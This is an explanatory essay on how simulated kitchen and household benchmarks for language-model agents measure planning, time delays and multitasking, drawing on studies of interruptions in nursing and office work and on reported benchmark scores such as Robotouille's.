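# How well simulated embodied benchmarks test scheduling, interruption and multitasking in language-model agents

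## Simulated environments for testing agents, and what it means for a test to be valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A simulated embodied benchmark sets its tasks in a small artificial world, usually a kitchen or a home, and gives the system control of a body there. The body may be a robot arm, a cartoon cook or just a position in a written description. Most of the tasks are domestic, such as washing an apple and putting it in the fridge, making two sandwiches or finding a laptop. Mistakes such as dropping a plate do no real damage, and every system can start from exactly the same kitchen.

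Language models produce text, so a model needs other software to act in a simulated environment, for example to wash an apple. This software, called the harness, gives the model observations and tools and carries out its actions. The model and harness together are called an agent system. Researchers now use some simulated environments to test whether agent systems can plan and schedule several jobs at once, as cooks and office managers do.

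### The loop

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the parts of a simulated world. A state is a list of objects and true-or-false facts about them, such as that the cabinet is open or the rag is on the window. An action is a name plus the objects it applies to, such as soak(rag). A transition function, M: S × A → S, takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The paper's function is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

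The remaining part is the goal check, which *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines as a reward r that equals 1 if the current state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The paper also distinguishes low-level from high-level actions. A low-level action is a single movement, such as going forward 0.1 m. A high-level action, such as "find a hand towel", combines many movements, since a robot would have to turn, scan the room and walk to carry it out. Tests of planning mostly use high-level actions, so they generally do not measure motor skill.

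An episode is a loop over these parts. The harness shows the model the instruction and an observation, which usually covers only what the body can see from where it stands. The model produces text, and the harness extracts an action from it. The simulator then applies the transition function, and the harness returns the new observation to the model. The loop ends when the goal check succeeds or the agent system reaches its step limit.

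*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) converts household tasks from an older visual benchmark, ALFRED, into text games with matching 3D scenes. Suppose the instruction is to put a hot potato on the countertop. The opening text lists places in the kitchen, including a fridge, a microwave and some drawers, but not their contents. The model sends commands to go to the fridge and open it, and the simulator lists a potato and a tomato. The model then tries to take "potato 2", which does not exist, and the simulator returns "Nothing happens", as it does after any failed action. The model corrects the name, takes the potato, heats it in the microwave and puts it on the countertop. The goal check finds a hot potato there, and the episode counts as a success. If the model had skipped the microwave, the episode would have failed, though ALFWorld also keeps a finer score that would have credited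 one of three goal conditions.

Heating a potato took one action and finished immediately, so the agent never had to wait or find something else to do in the meantime.

The harness also affects the result. In Yang and colleagues' harness, the model describes the current image, reflects on its past actions, reasons about the goal, writes a plan in words and then converts the plan into a list of executable actions. If an action fails, the model plans again from the latest state. When they removed the simulator's feedback messages, success on basic household tasks fell by 10% for GPT-4o and 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they removed the ten worked examples from the prompt, success dropped to around 40%. The models had not changed, so a score from such a test measures the whole agent system, not the model alone.

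### Origins

The early simulated environments were built for purposes other than testing language models, though some are still in use. Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), in *VirtualHome*, paid crowd workers to write household activities as small programs. The program for "watch TV" was to walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit and watch. They collected 2,821 such programs and animated the most common actions in 3D homes, partly to produce video for training vision systems. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, leave them for 20 timesteps and serve the soup. They tested whether programs trained with copies of themselves could cooperate with people, and found that they did so badly. ALFWorld came next,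 built to test whether skills that a program learns in text carry over to a rendered 3D house. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still uses it, with a language model that chooses among ten skills such as "open", "heat" and "clean".

### Worlds that stand still

In most of these worlds, nothing happens until the agent acts. One reason is that actions take full effect immediately, as with the microwave above. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025), a cooking benchmark whose jobs take time, compares itself with sixteen earlier benchmarks, embodied and otherwise. Only two of them, Overcooked-AI and AsyncHow, had time delays, and AsyncHow is a set of planning problems with no world to act in. ALFWorld and VirtualHome had no delays.

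The other reason is that the simulator stops while the model thinks. Every environment has a simulated clock, a rule for how time passes inside it. The rule may tie time to actions, to the tokens (word fragments) that the model generates, or to a continuous count of seconds. Actions are the most common choice. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes the usual evaluation of language-model agents this way: the environment halts before each move, and the agent has unlimited computation. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), the same holds for conventional training, and the arrangement suits coding well enough, since a file does not normally change while a programmer considers it. It is less suited to cooking, because food on a stove keeps heating while the cook thinks.

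*AutoPILOT* (2026) describes a script that tests a set of video games by stopping all actions for 60 seconds and checking whether the attempt fails, the world keeps changing without harm, or nothing happens. ALFWorld would belong to the last group, as would a simulated kitchen where soup takes 20 timesteps to cook but time advances only when somebody acts.

### Planning and scheduling

Planning means choosing and ordering actions so that each is possible when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the instruction. Scheduling means deciding when each job runs and which resources it uses. The hot potato task requires planning but hardly any scheduling, because it is a single job and every step is instantaneous.

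Two correct plans can take different amounts of time, as in a burger example from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (the durations here are illustrative). The patty needs 10 minutes on the stove without attention, the lettuce takes 4 minutes to chop, and assembly takes 1 minute once both are ready. A cook who chops while the patty fries finishes in 11 minutes, while one who chops before starting the patty finishes in 15. Both cooks perform the same actions, so a test that checks only for a finished burger gives them the same score.

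Operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with such problems, has a small vocabulary for them:

- Precedence is a requirement that one job end before another begins. Frying and chopping both precede assembly.
- A release time is the earliest moment at which a job can start, for instance when a customer's order comes in.
- A deadline is a time after which completing a task no longer counts, or counts for less.
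- Makespan is the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last, here 11 or 15 minutes.
- Preemption is stopping a job before it is finished in order to do something else, with the intention of completing it later. Chopping allows this easily. A soufflé in the oven does not.

Let job *j* have duration *p*ⱼ, release time *r*ⱼ, deadline *d*ⱼ, start time *S*ⱼ and finish time *C*ⱼ. A schedule must satisfy *S*ⱼ ≥ *r*ⱼ and *C*ⱼ ≤ *d*ⱼ, and *S*ⱼ ≥ *C*ᵢ wherever job *i* precedes job *j*. No two jobs may occupy the same burner or pair of hands at the same time. Without preemption, *C*ⱼ = *S*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ. The makespan is the largest *C*ⱼ minus the smallest *S*ⱼ.

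With a 12-minute deadline, one of the two burgers would pass and the other would fail. Some versions of Overcooked have deadlines. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses a version in which orders keep appearing during play, each with a strict deadline, and a failed delivery loses points. This version has both release times and deadlines, so a player who knows every recipe can still lose. However, in an environment where every effect is immediate and a single agent does one thing at a time, the makespan is the number of actions, so interleaving two independent jobs saves only some walking.

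### What mainstream embodied tests measure

The best-known recent tests measure planning. Li and colleagues divide the work into four abilities and test each separately. Goal interpretation turns an English instruction into a formal goal. Subgoal decomposition breaks that goal into intermediate states. For cleaning a fridge, these are a wet cloth, the cloth in the agent's hand, the agent next to the fridge, and a clean fridge, in that order. Action sequencing produces the actions, and transition modelling states what each action requires and changes. They ran 18 language models on tasks from VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, another household simulator, and sorted the failures by type. Plans often broke down before the end (45.2%), most often because a step was missing (19.5%). A typical case was an attempt to take something out of a closed box.

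Their goals are formulas in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its only connective for time is "then". The formula "φ₁ then φ₂" is true of an episode if there is some step *k* such that φ₁ holds in the part up to *k* and φ₂ in the part after it. The fragment can express the order of events but not a duration or a deadline, and the implementation lacked "until", so the test cannot include a goal such as keeping the soup warm until the guests arrive.

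EmbodiedBench is broader, with 1,128 tasks in four environments, two with high-level household actions and two with low-level navigation and arm movements. The tasks fall into six subsets covering basic tasks, common sense, complex instructions, spatial awareness, visual appearance and long horizon. None of them concerns timing or interruption. The long-horizon subset comes nearest, and it was the hardest for most models. In one of the household environments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96% of the basic tasks and 58% of the long ones. But each long task is a single job with many steps, typically more than 15, rather than several jobs that compete for attention. The 30-step limit on household tasks works as a loose deadline, but it counts only actions, not time spent thinking.

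One task in *EmbodiedBench* is to put a pan with an apple in it in the fridge. The agent can hold only one object at a time, so it has to put the apple in the pan before it puts the pan in the fridge. Stanford AIMS Lab's page for the benchmark, which collects answers from 11 models, records a solve rate of zero for this task. Nothing in the task depends on time, since the apple won't spoil and nobody else needs the fridge.

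All these results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. They can still help show what the tests measure. Yang and colleagues present EmbodiedBench as a test of agents that use vision. When they withheld the images, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.7% to 17.4% in navigation but rose slightly, from 56.3% to 58.0%, on the ALFRED household tasks. The household tasks most likely measured the ability to plan from text, and evidently did not measure vision.

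### Validity

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. By this standard, the household tasks are a fair test of planning but a poor test of vision, at least for GPT-4o. Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with or predict performance outside the test. An exam for cooks has criterion validity if those who do well on it later do well in restaurants, whatever the exam looks like.

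Making a test more lifelike can reduce its construct validity. Krohn, Tromp and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Evaluation of Virtual Reality Paradigms in Clinical Neuropsychology*, point out that a virtual world gives the person being tested more freedom than a paper test does, and that this freedom may call on abilities other than the intended one. A difference in scores is then hard to attribute to the intended ability. The same problem arises in a simulated kitchen, where an agent may burn the soup because it scheduled badly or because it could not find the spoon.

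The phrase "ecologically valid", which many writers use for lifelike tests, has become too loose to be of much use. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* reports that researchers apply it to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, often without defining it clearly. Neuropsychologists, who use tests to judge how patients will manage at home and at work, have two better terms, verisimilitude and veridicality. Verisimilitude is how closely the mental demands of a test resemble those of everyday life, which is a matter of judgement. Veridicality is how closely test scores are related to measures of everyday functioning, which can be measured empirically, usually as a correlation.

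A test that more closely resembles real life does not necessarily predict real-world functioning better. Tyburski, Mak and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Dysfunctions in Schizophrenia*, review a computer task in which patients prepare a meeting in a virtual office: they seat the guests, fetch equipment and make drinks according to rules. Scores on a plain version correlated significantly with two scales of real-world functioning. Another version was made more like an actual office by adding interruptions, unexpected outcomes and things to remember for later, and its scores did not correlate significantly with the two scales used to check it. Each finding rests on a single study of patients, and a correlation that misses significance may still exist, so this is weak evidence that the additions did any harm. It does show that they did not guarantee a significant correlation. Horan, Moore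 and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, draw the same general conclusion, that higher verisimilitude (resemblance to real life) does not ensure stronger veridicality (the relation between scores and real-world functioning). Traditional tests with abstract shapes and digits, though artificial, still correlate with patients' everyday functioning at about 0.20 to 0.30, which corresponds to 4% to 9% of the variation between people.

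Judging a simulated kitchen or home as a test means asking which demands of real work it reproduces and what we can conclude from a score in it. A kitchen with timers, rival cooks and a ringing telephone may look much more like work than ALFWorld does, but its scores may still fail to predict how an agent system would perform in a real job. The frozen kitchens have a more basic limitation, because a perfect score in one is good evidence that an agent system can put steps in a workable order, but not that it would start the patty before the lettuce.

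## Interruption and multitasking in human work

Knowing what happens when people do several jobs at once helps us judge what a simulated kitchen leaves out. Researchers have mostly studied this by following workers and recording every change of activity, often to the second. Much of this research took place in hospitals, where a forgotten step can harm a patient.

An interruption is an event, not caused by the worker, that draws them away from an unfinished task or changes it. Resumption is returning to the suspended task and continuing it from the current state of the world. Many field studies also count as interruptions the times when people choose to break off a task, for instance to chat, so their figures need careful interpretation.

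### Hospital wards

Prates and Silva (2016), in *Interruptions of activities experienced by nursing professionals in an intensive care unit*, observed 33 nursing staff in two intensive care units of a Brazilian teaching hospital, for three hours each. In those 99 hours they carried out 739 activities, such as giving drugs and dressing wounds, and 46.8% of the activities were interrupted at least once. There were 778 interruptions, or 7.85 an hour, and three-quarters of them lasted less than a minute. Other health workers caused about half of all interruptions and patients caused under 3%, although patient care was the most common reason for interrupting. Record-keeping was interrupted on 82 of 121 occasions.

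Interruption rates vary considerably between studies, partly because researchers count different things. Prates and Silva counted anything that diverted a nurse's attention, even a television programme, and in 42% of cases the nurse carried on working. In *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method*, Ballermann, Shaw and colleagues (2011) used a stricter rule in two Canadian intensive care units. They recorded an interruption only when something external appeared to make a person stop one task and start another, and found 3.3 an hour for nurses and 3.8 for doctors. If we count only the cases in which the Brazilian staff stopped working, their rate falls from 7.85 to about 4.5 an hour, much closer to the Canadian rates.

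People can respond to an interruption by switching to the new task or by doing both at once, and writers use "multitasking" for either. Shan, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, distinguished the two when they observed 145 nurses in a Chinese teaching hospital, each for one shift, and timed their work on electronic patient records. The nurses had 2,871 interruptions, or 14.03 an hour. They switched tasks in 71% of cases and did two things at once in the other 29%, mostly when a colleague spoke to them. The records needed about 33 minutes of work per shift but took about 85 minutes from start to finish. The nurses spent most of the extra time on the tasks they switched to, so the finishing time could not be predicted from the amount of record-keeping alone.

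In *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses*, Hong and Lee (2025) observed 11 nurses for about 180 hours on two wards of a South Korean hospital and found a different balance between multitasking and task switching. The nurses were interrupted 11.21 times an hour on one ward and 9.27 on the other. They did both tasks at once in about half of cases and switched in about 35%. During record-keeping, they did both at once in 78 of 81 cases, nearly the reverse of what Shan and colleagues saw in the same kind of work. The observers in the two studies may have distinguished multitasking from switching differently, so neither ratio is a safe target for a simulation.

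Hong and Lee also found that in roughly one case in seven, the nurse neither switched to the new task nor did both at once, but refused it, put it off or passed it to somebody else. Nurses who were talking to a patient or a relative usually switched, while those handling medication usually kept going and dealt with the interruption at the same time. Multitasking may not be the best policy when handling medication, since a mistake can be dangerous.

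Tasks overlap even more in emergency departments. A time-and-motion study described in *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* found that consultants performed 101 separate tasks an hour, which overlapped enough that each hour contained 77 minutes of activity.

### Offices

In the most detailed comparable study of office workers, *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris shadowed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company for over 700 hours. They grouped phone calls, emails and conversations into larger units of work with a common purpose, such as fixing a fault in a client's application. Each person had about 12 of these units in progress and spent an average of 11 minutes on one before moving to another.

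Interruptions, including lunch and personal breaks, ended 57.1% of these stretches of work. People interrupted themselves in 52% of those cases, so outside events ended only about 27% of all stretches. The timing of these events also depended partly on whether the worker was busy. Workers in neighbouring cubicles could hear when a colleague was busy, and often waited for a phone call to end before they spoke. These neighbours interrupted each other more than people who sat apart did, but they also worked for longer before each switch.

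The workers resumed 77.2% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds and work on more than two other things. The standard deviation was 55 minutes, so a few very long gaps probably raised the average. In 90% of cases the observers saw nobody prompt the return. The gap averaged 21 minutes in these cases, compared with about an hour when a call or a visitor prompted the return. The observers could not see every cue, though, and a half-written document left open on the screen may have reminded people as effectively as a colleague.

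These figures come from one company and predate the widespread use of workplace chat and remote work. More recent research does not suggest that office work has become calmer. *Work interruptions of office workers* cites estimates that information workers spend over two hours a day dealing with interruptions and need several minutes to recover after each email interruption.

### Lags and errors

Psychologists divide an interruption into stages. Suppose a cook is adding ingredients to a soup when the telephone rings. The interruption lag is the few seconds between the ring and picking up the phone, when the cook knows a break is coming but can still attend to the soup. The resumption lag is the time from the end of the call to the cook's next action on the soup.

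Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, proposed that people resume more easily if they use the interruption lag to prepare, for instance by noting what they were about to do. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, tested this with simple multi-move puzzles. A chance to prepare reduced the time people took to resume, but changing the visual cues after the interruption made it harder for them to recall their goal. For example, a cook who was about to add salt and remembers where the jar was would find it harder to resume if someone had moved it.

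The usual explanation is the memory-for-goals theory, which holds that each goal in memory has a level of activation and the most active goal guides behaviour. During an interruption, the old goal fades while the new one is in use. To resume, the person has to reactivate the old goal, often with the help of a cue, and this takes time and sometimes fails.

Typical failures are sequence errors, in which a person skips or repeats a step, such as salting the soup. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick gave people a task with a fixed order of steps and found that interruptions averaging only 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors, while those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase, so people apparently lost their place without becoming generally careless. Similarly, an office worker in a study by Mark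 and colleagues described forgetting what he had been testing and testing it again.

A person may also never return to an interrupted task. Remembering to return later, at a set time or when a cue appears, depends on prospective memory. *Interruption science as a research field* reports that people never resume about a quarter of interrupted activities. This is close to the 22.8% that workers studied by Mark and colleagues did not resume on the same day. However, those workers may have resumed some of the tasks the next morning, and the count left out interruptions in the last hour of the day. Failing to return isn't always a mistake, since a colleague may have finished the job or the patient's treatment may have changed.

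### Evidence that interruptions do less harm

Interruptions do not affect all kinds of work in the same way. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which trainee doctors diagnosed written cases. In the first, with 42 trainees, puzzles interrupted half of the cases for one group, and the trainees could then reread the whole case. The interruptions had no significant effect on accuracy or time. The second, with 78 trainees, used realistic requests from nurses and colleagues. These came between the patient's history and the test results, and trainees could not return to the history. Mean accuracy was 0.95 with interruptions and 0.94 without, on a scale from 0 to 2. The third experiment, with 30 trainees under time pressure, also found no significant difference.

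The interrupted groups were slower in all three experiments, but significantly so only in the second, where they took 699 seconds per case against 505. The researchers do not report subtracting the time trainees spent answering the requests, so some of this gap may be the extra work. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018) telephoned radiologists about three minutes into a difficult scan and asked them to look at another patient. The first call added more than two minutes to the original case, not counting the time spent on the second patient, and did not affect accuracy.

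One possible reason is that a scan or a written case still contains most of what the doctor needs after an interruption, while a sequence of steps may leave no trace of where the person stopped. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a real effect on accuracy. Alajaji and colleagues suspect that a computer room was too simple a setting. Their patients did not get worse while the doctor was away, just as nothing changes in a simulated kitchen that pauses while the model thinks.

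*Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of emergency departments. Only one directly examined task errors, and it linked interruptions and multitasking to more errors. Together, the 19 studies did not establish that interruptions harm patients. Some interruptions are useful because they bring information that the worker needs. A manager in Mark and colleagues' study called interruptions about his current work "interactions" and all others "disruptions". A test that rewards an agent for ignoring every interruption would therefore also reward it for ignoring useful information.

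Frequent interruptions can improve one aspect of performance while worsening another. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) taught people to judge five properties of a digit in a fixed order, such as its colour and whether it was odd. A letter-sorting task sometimes interrupted them, after which they had to resume at the correct step. The analysis covered 89 people in four groups, who were interrupted between 24 and 214 times.

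The group with the most interruptions resumed faster than the group with the fewest (1.68 seconds against 2.34) and made fewer sequence errors (4% against 13.7%). But on runs without interruptions, the most-interrupted group was slower (1.46 seconds per step against 1.05). People who expect interruptions seem to prepare for them, and preparing slows their work when none comes. The memory-for-goals theory alone does not predict this slowdown, since more practice at retrieving the goals should have helped on both kinds of run.

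The time difference between interrupted and uninterrupted steps shrank from about 1.3 seconds to 0.2, but more than a third of that apparent improvement came from slower uninterrupted steps. A benchmark that reports only the difference could give a good score to an agent system that has become worse at uninterrupted work, so it should report the times for both kinds of step.

### What this work demands

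A simulated world that is meant to resemble this kind of work would have to reproduce at least the following demands.

- Events arrive at times the worker does not choose, often in the middle of an action. Drew and colleagues cite an average of 72 phone calls to on-call radiologists in a 12-hour night shift.
- Durations are uncertain. Ballermann and colleagues timed 14,928 tasks, with a median of 34 seconds, a mean of 78 seconds and a maximum of 39 minutes.
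- The worker has to judge priority. *SPRINT Through Tasks*, a course for emergency doctors, points out that 14 waiting tasks allow over 87 billion possible orders. Most of the differences between them hardly matter, but seeing the sickest patient last does. In a Swiss hospital, *Computer usage and task-switching during resident’s working day* found that doctors switched tasks every four minutes on average, but two to three times less often during important medical work.
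- The worker has to remember what they suspended, usually without anybody telling them. Four of Radović and colleagues' participants used their fingers to mark keys for particular steps, and the researchers excluded them because this replaced memory. An agent system that can reread a log of its actions has a similar advantage.
- The task may have changed by the time the worker returns, so the old plan may no longer fit.
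- Workers share people and equipment. Ballermann and colleagues saw several nurses work together on one patient, for example to bathe someone heavy and sedated, and about a tenth of the interruptions that Hong and Lee traced to a source came from faulty equipment.
- Lateness has a cost. Some of the studies that Klanjšek and colleagues reviewed linked interruptions to delays in triage, the sorting of new patients by urgency, and a patient who needs treatment quickly may get worse while waiting.

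## Tasks that take time: starting one job while another runs

A cook can have several jobs in progress at once partly because some, such as simmering rice or heating an oven, need no attention. To test whether an agent system uses waiting time for other jobs, a simulator needs delayed effects, which are results that appear some time after the action that started them.

### How a simulator represents a delay

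ALFWorld heats a potato instantly, but Robotouille, the cooking benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, separates the start of cooking from its end. When the agent chooses "cook" for a patty on a stove, the simulator adds the fact "is cooking" to the state, then replaces it with "is cooked" after a number of steps set in a settings file. In the published example, a patty takes 3 steps. Unlike cooking, cutting occupies the agent throughout, because the agent has to repeat the action (3 times for a lettuce in the same file).

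The simulated clock advances one step per action, including "Do nothing". An agent can wait for the patty, but each step of waiting counts towards its total.

Delays also make planning harder, because the state must include the time left on each job. If *n* items can each have up to *d* steps left, the timers multiply the number of possible states by up to (*d* + 1)ⁿ. Three items with 3-step delays give up to 4³ = 64 times as many states.

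Suppose putting a patty on the stove takes 1 step and the patty then cooks for 3. Cutting the lettuce takes 3 steps, and assembly takes 2 once both are ready. A cook who waits for the patty to finish before cutting the lettuce needs 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 9 steps. Cutting the lettuce before starting the patty also takes 9. A cook who starts the patty and cuts the lettuce while it cooks needs 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

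No schedule can be shorter than 6 steps, because the cook has to perform 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 actions and can perform only one per step. The patty sets the same limit, since starting it, cooking it and assembling the burger must happen in that order and take 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 steps. In general, the makespan is at least the larger of the total hands-on work and the longest chain of dependent jobs. If the patty took 5 steps to cook, the chain would take 8 steps. The cook would then be idle for 2 of them even in the best schedule, so idle time alone is not evidence of bad scheduling.

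### Robotouille's first results

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published their results in 2025 and tested models that are now old. They compared two datasets, each with 10 tasks and 10 randomly varied instances of each task. In the synchronous dataset, the agent assembles sandwiches and burgers from meat that is already cooked, so no process continues without the agent. In the asynchronous dataset, the meat is raw, and some tasks add fried food or soup, which requires the agent to fill a pot and boil the water.

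An attempt counted as a success if the agent reached the goal within 1.5 times the optimal number of steps. The best agent was GPT-4o with ReAct, a harness in which the model writes some reasoning and one action, sees the new state and repeats. It succeeded on 47% of the synchronous instances and 11% of the asynchronous ones. When GPT-4o had to write the whole plan in advance, with reasoning but no feedback, it succeeded on 14% of the synchronous instances and 1% of the asynchronous ones.

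The success rule is too lenient to show whether an agent overlaps its jobs. In the burger example, the limit of 1.5 times the optimum is exactly 9 steps, so an agent that does nothing while the patty cooks still passes. The actual tasks leave even more room because they include walking and carrying. The shortest asynchronous sandwich task needs at least 21 steps, and the limit is 31. It has one piece of chicken to cook, so if cooking takes 3 steps, needless waiting adds at most 3.

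The number of steps in successful attempts is more informative. In the synchronous dataset, 55% of GPT-4o's successful runs took the optimal number of steps, compared with only 9% (1 of 11) in the asynchronous dataset. Most of the others took up to a quarter more steps than necessary. The agent usually started the slow jobs early but then wasted steps, for instance by waiting while something cooked.

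### Did the delays cause the gap?

Time delays may not fully explain GPT-4o's drop from 47% to 11%. The asynchronous tasks are also longer, with a mean optimal length of 43 steps against about 30 in the other dataset, and a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong.

Task length does not fully explain GPT-4o's lower success rate on asynchronous tasks. It solved 3 of 10 instances of a synchronous task that takes 44 steps, but only 1 of 40 instances of the four asynchronous tasks that take 42 to 46 steps.

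Another possible explanation is that the asynchronous kitchens give the agent more places to break a rule that has nothing to do with time. In both datasets, more than 90% of the failures came from breaking the kitchen's rules or misreading the goal. One rule requires a station to hold a single item before the agent can use it, so the agent can't cut two onions on one board. Breaking this rule accounted for 25% of synchronous failures and 53% of asynchronous ones. In the asynchronous kitchens, the agent can break it at stoves, fryers and sinks as well as at cutting boards. In one run, with a version of the harness that repeated the rules before every action, the agent needed a stove that had bread on it. It repeatedly picked up the bread, noticed that its hands were full and put the bread back on the same stove.

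The best test of the delays themselves is a matched comparison in the paper's appendix, which set the cooking time to zero in the first three asynchronous tasks and left the recipes unchanged. GPT-4o's success rates on the three tasks were 50%, 60% and 50% without the delay and 20%, 30% and 40% with it, or 16 successes out of 30 against 9 out of 30. If the delay made no difference, chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The three tasks are among the easier ones, and the result may not hold for harder tasks such as making soup.

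Even if the delay did cause these failures, the agent may not have been scheduling badly. In a separate experiment on the same three tasks, the researchers gave GPT-4o a fuller explanation of the rules. The model then broke the station rule less often, but 7 of its 18 remaining failures came from misreading the state, typically by assuming that any meat on a stove was cooked. That assumption is safe when cooking is instant. A delay therefore tests whether the agent checks that a job has finished, as well as whether it does other work in the meantime.

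Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also report that runs in which the agent prioritised the slow jobs succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 6% for other runs. They suggest that prioritising made the plans short enough to fit within the step limit. But the agent may have prioritised well on the easier tasks, and waiting uses few of the allowed steps. The 11% success rate mostly reflects trouble with longer tasks and more equipment, though the delays probably lowered it further.

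### Scores from 2026

Newer agent systems do much better on Robotouille. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) tested GiG, a harness that stores the kitchen as a graph of objects and relations, warns the model when it returns to an earlier state, and lists the immediate result of every possible action. GiG can also retrieve actions from a bank of 50 earlier successes. *HaReCAP* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a newer model with ReCAP, a harness that breaks a goal into a tree of subtasks. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) used a small language model only to translate between text and formal facts, and left the planning to conventional planning software.

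| Source | Model | Harness | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-4o | ReAct | 47% | 11% |
| Li, Yan and Mortazavi | Qwen3-235B | ReAct | 74% | 31% |
| Li, Yan and Mortazavi | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 92% | 60% |
| Li, Yan and Mortazavi | Qwen3-235B | GiG with stored successes | 97% | 82% |
| Li, Yan and Mortazavi | DeepSeek-R1 | GiG with stored successes | 88% | 86% |
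| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | ReCAP | 75% | 46% |
| Song and Hoehndorf | GPT-5.1 | ReAct | 63.6% | 24.7% |
| Song and Hoehndorf | Qwen2.5-7B | MemPlan | 71.2% | 41.3% |

The scores cannot be ranked against each other because researchers have changed the step limit. Li, Yan and Mortazavi allowed 3 times the optimal number of steps, while *ReCAP* (2025), which introduced that harness, allowed 4 times. On the 21-step chicken sandwich, Qwen3-235B with GiG and stored successes passed all 10 instances in an average of 35 steps. The original limit was 31, so at least some of these runs would have failed under it.

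GPT-5.1 is newer and generally stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored less than half as high on the asynchronous tasks with the same type of harness. This is most likely because the set-ups differed, for example in the prompt or the step limit.

The highest asynchronous scores also depended on help that an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have. GiG stored successful attempts at the same ten task types in other kitchen layouts, and these raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 59% to 86%. It also used the simulator's own rules to preview each action's result. With this help, the gap between the two datasets nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-R1, so a language model can overcome the difficulty of delays. The longest task, which requires soup, a burger, a chicken sandwich and fried onions, takes at least 82 steps, and DeepSeek-R1 still completed it in only 3 of 10 attempts. The table includes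 none of the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores do not show the current limit.

### Other ways to test overlapping jobs

AsyncHow, from *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024), contains 1,600 problems based on everyday instructions from the website wikiHow. Each problem lists some steps, their durations and which steps must come before others, and asks for the shortest possible total time. It assumes that unlimited helpers are available. The earliest finish time of a step is then its own duration plus the latest finish time among the steps it depends on:

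*C*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ + max *C*ᵢ, taken over all steps *i* that precede *j*.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, give a breakfast example. Heating the pan takes 5 minutes, and adding the butter then takes 10 seconds. Meanwhile, cracking the eggs takes 3 minutes and whisking them another 3. Pouring in the eggs takes 10 seconds, scrambling 10 minutes and serving 10 seconds. The butter is ready after 310 seconds and the eggs after 360, so pouring can begin at 360 and breakfast is ready at 360 + 10 + 600 + 10 = 980 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash listed every dependency correctly but answered 930, the result of pouring at 310 seconds, before the eggs are whisked.

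A single cook could not finish in 980 seconds, the benchmark's correct answer, either. Every step except heating the pan needs the cook's hands, and those steps add up to 990 seconds. Finishing in 980 requires somebody else to add the butter during the whisking. AsyncHow therefore tests whether a model can find the longest chain of steps, but not whether it can divide one worker's time. It is also nearly solved, since Zhang and colleagues found that four models averaged 94.4% accuracy on 320 of its problems without outside software.

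*TimeArena* (2024) is an interactive text world in which actions take time. The agent receives several cooking, housework or laboratory tasks at once and has to finish them as quickly as possible. Some actions occupy the agent, while others leave it free to start another. Objects can also be unavailable because they are in use. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, multitasked less effectively than people did. Like Robotouille's first results, this is weak evidence about current models, but TimeArena does test scheduling for a single worker, which AsyncHow leaves out.

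In all these tests, a finished job can wait indefinitely for the next step, but real food burns or goes cold. *Haste Makes Waste* (2025) adds time limits to a benchmark based on cooking recipes, so some actions must follow an earlier one within a certain time. If job *i* ends at *C*ᵢ and job *j* must start no more than *w* later, the start time *S*ⱼ must satisfy *S*ⱼ − *C*ᵢ ≤ *w*.

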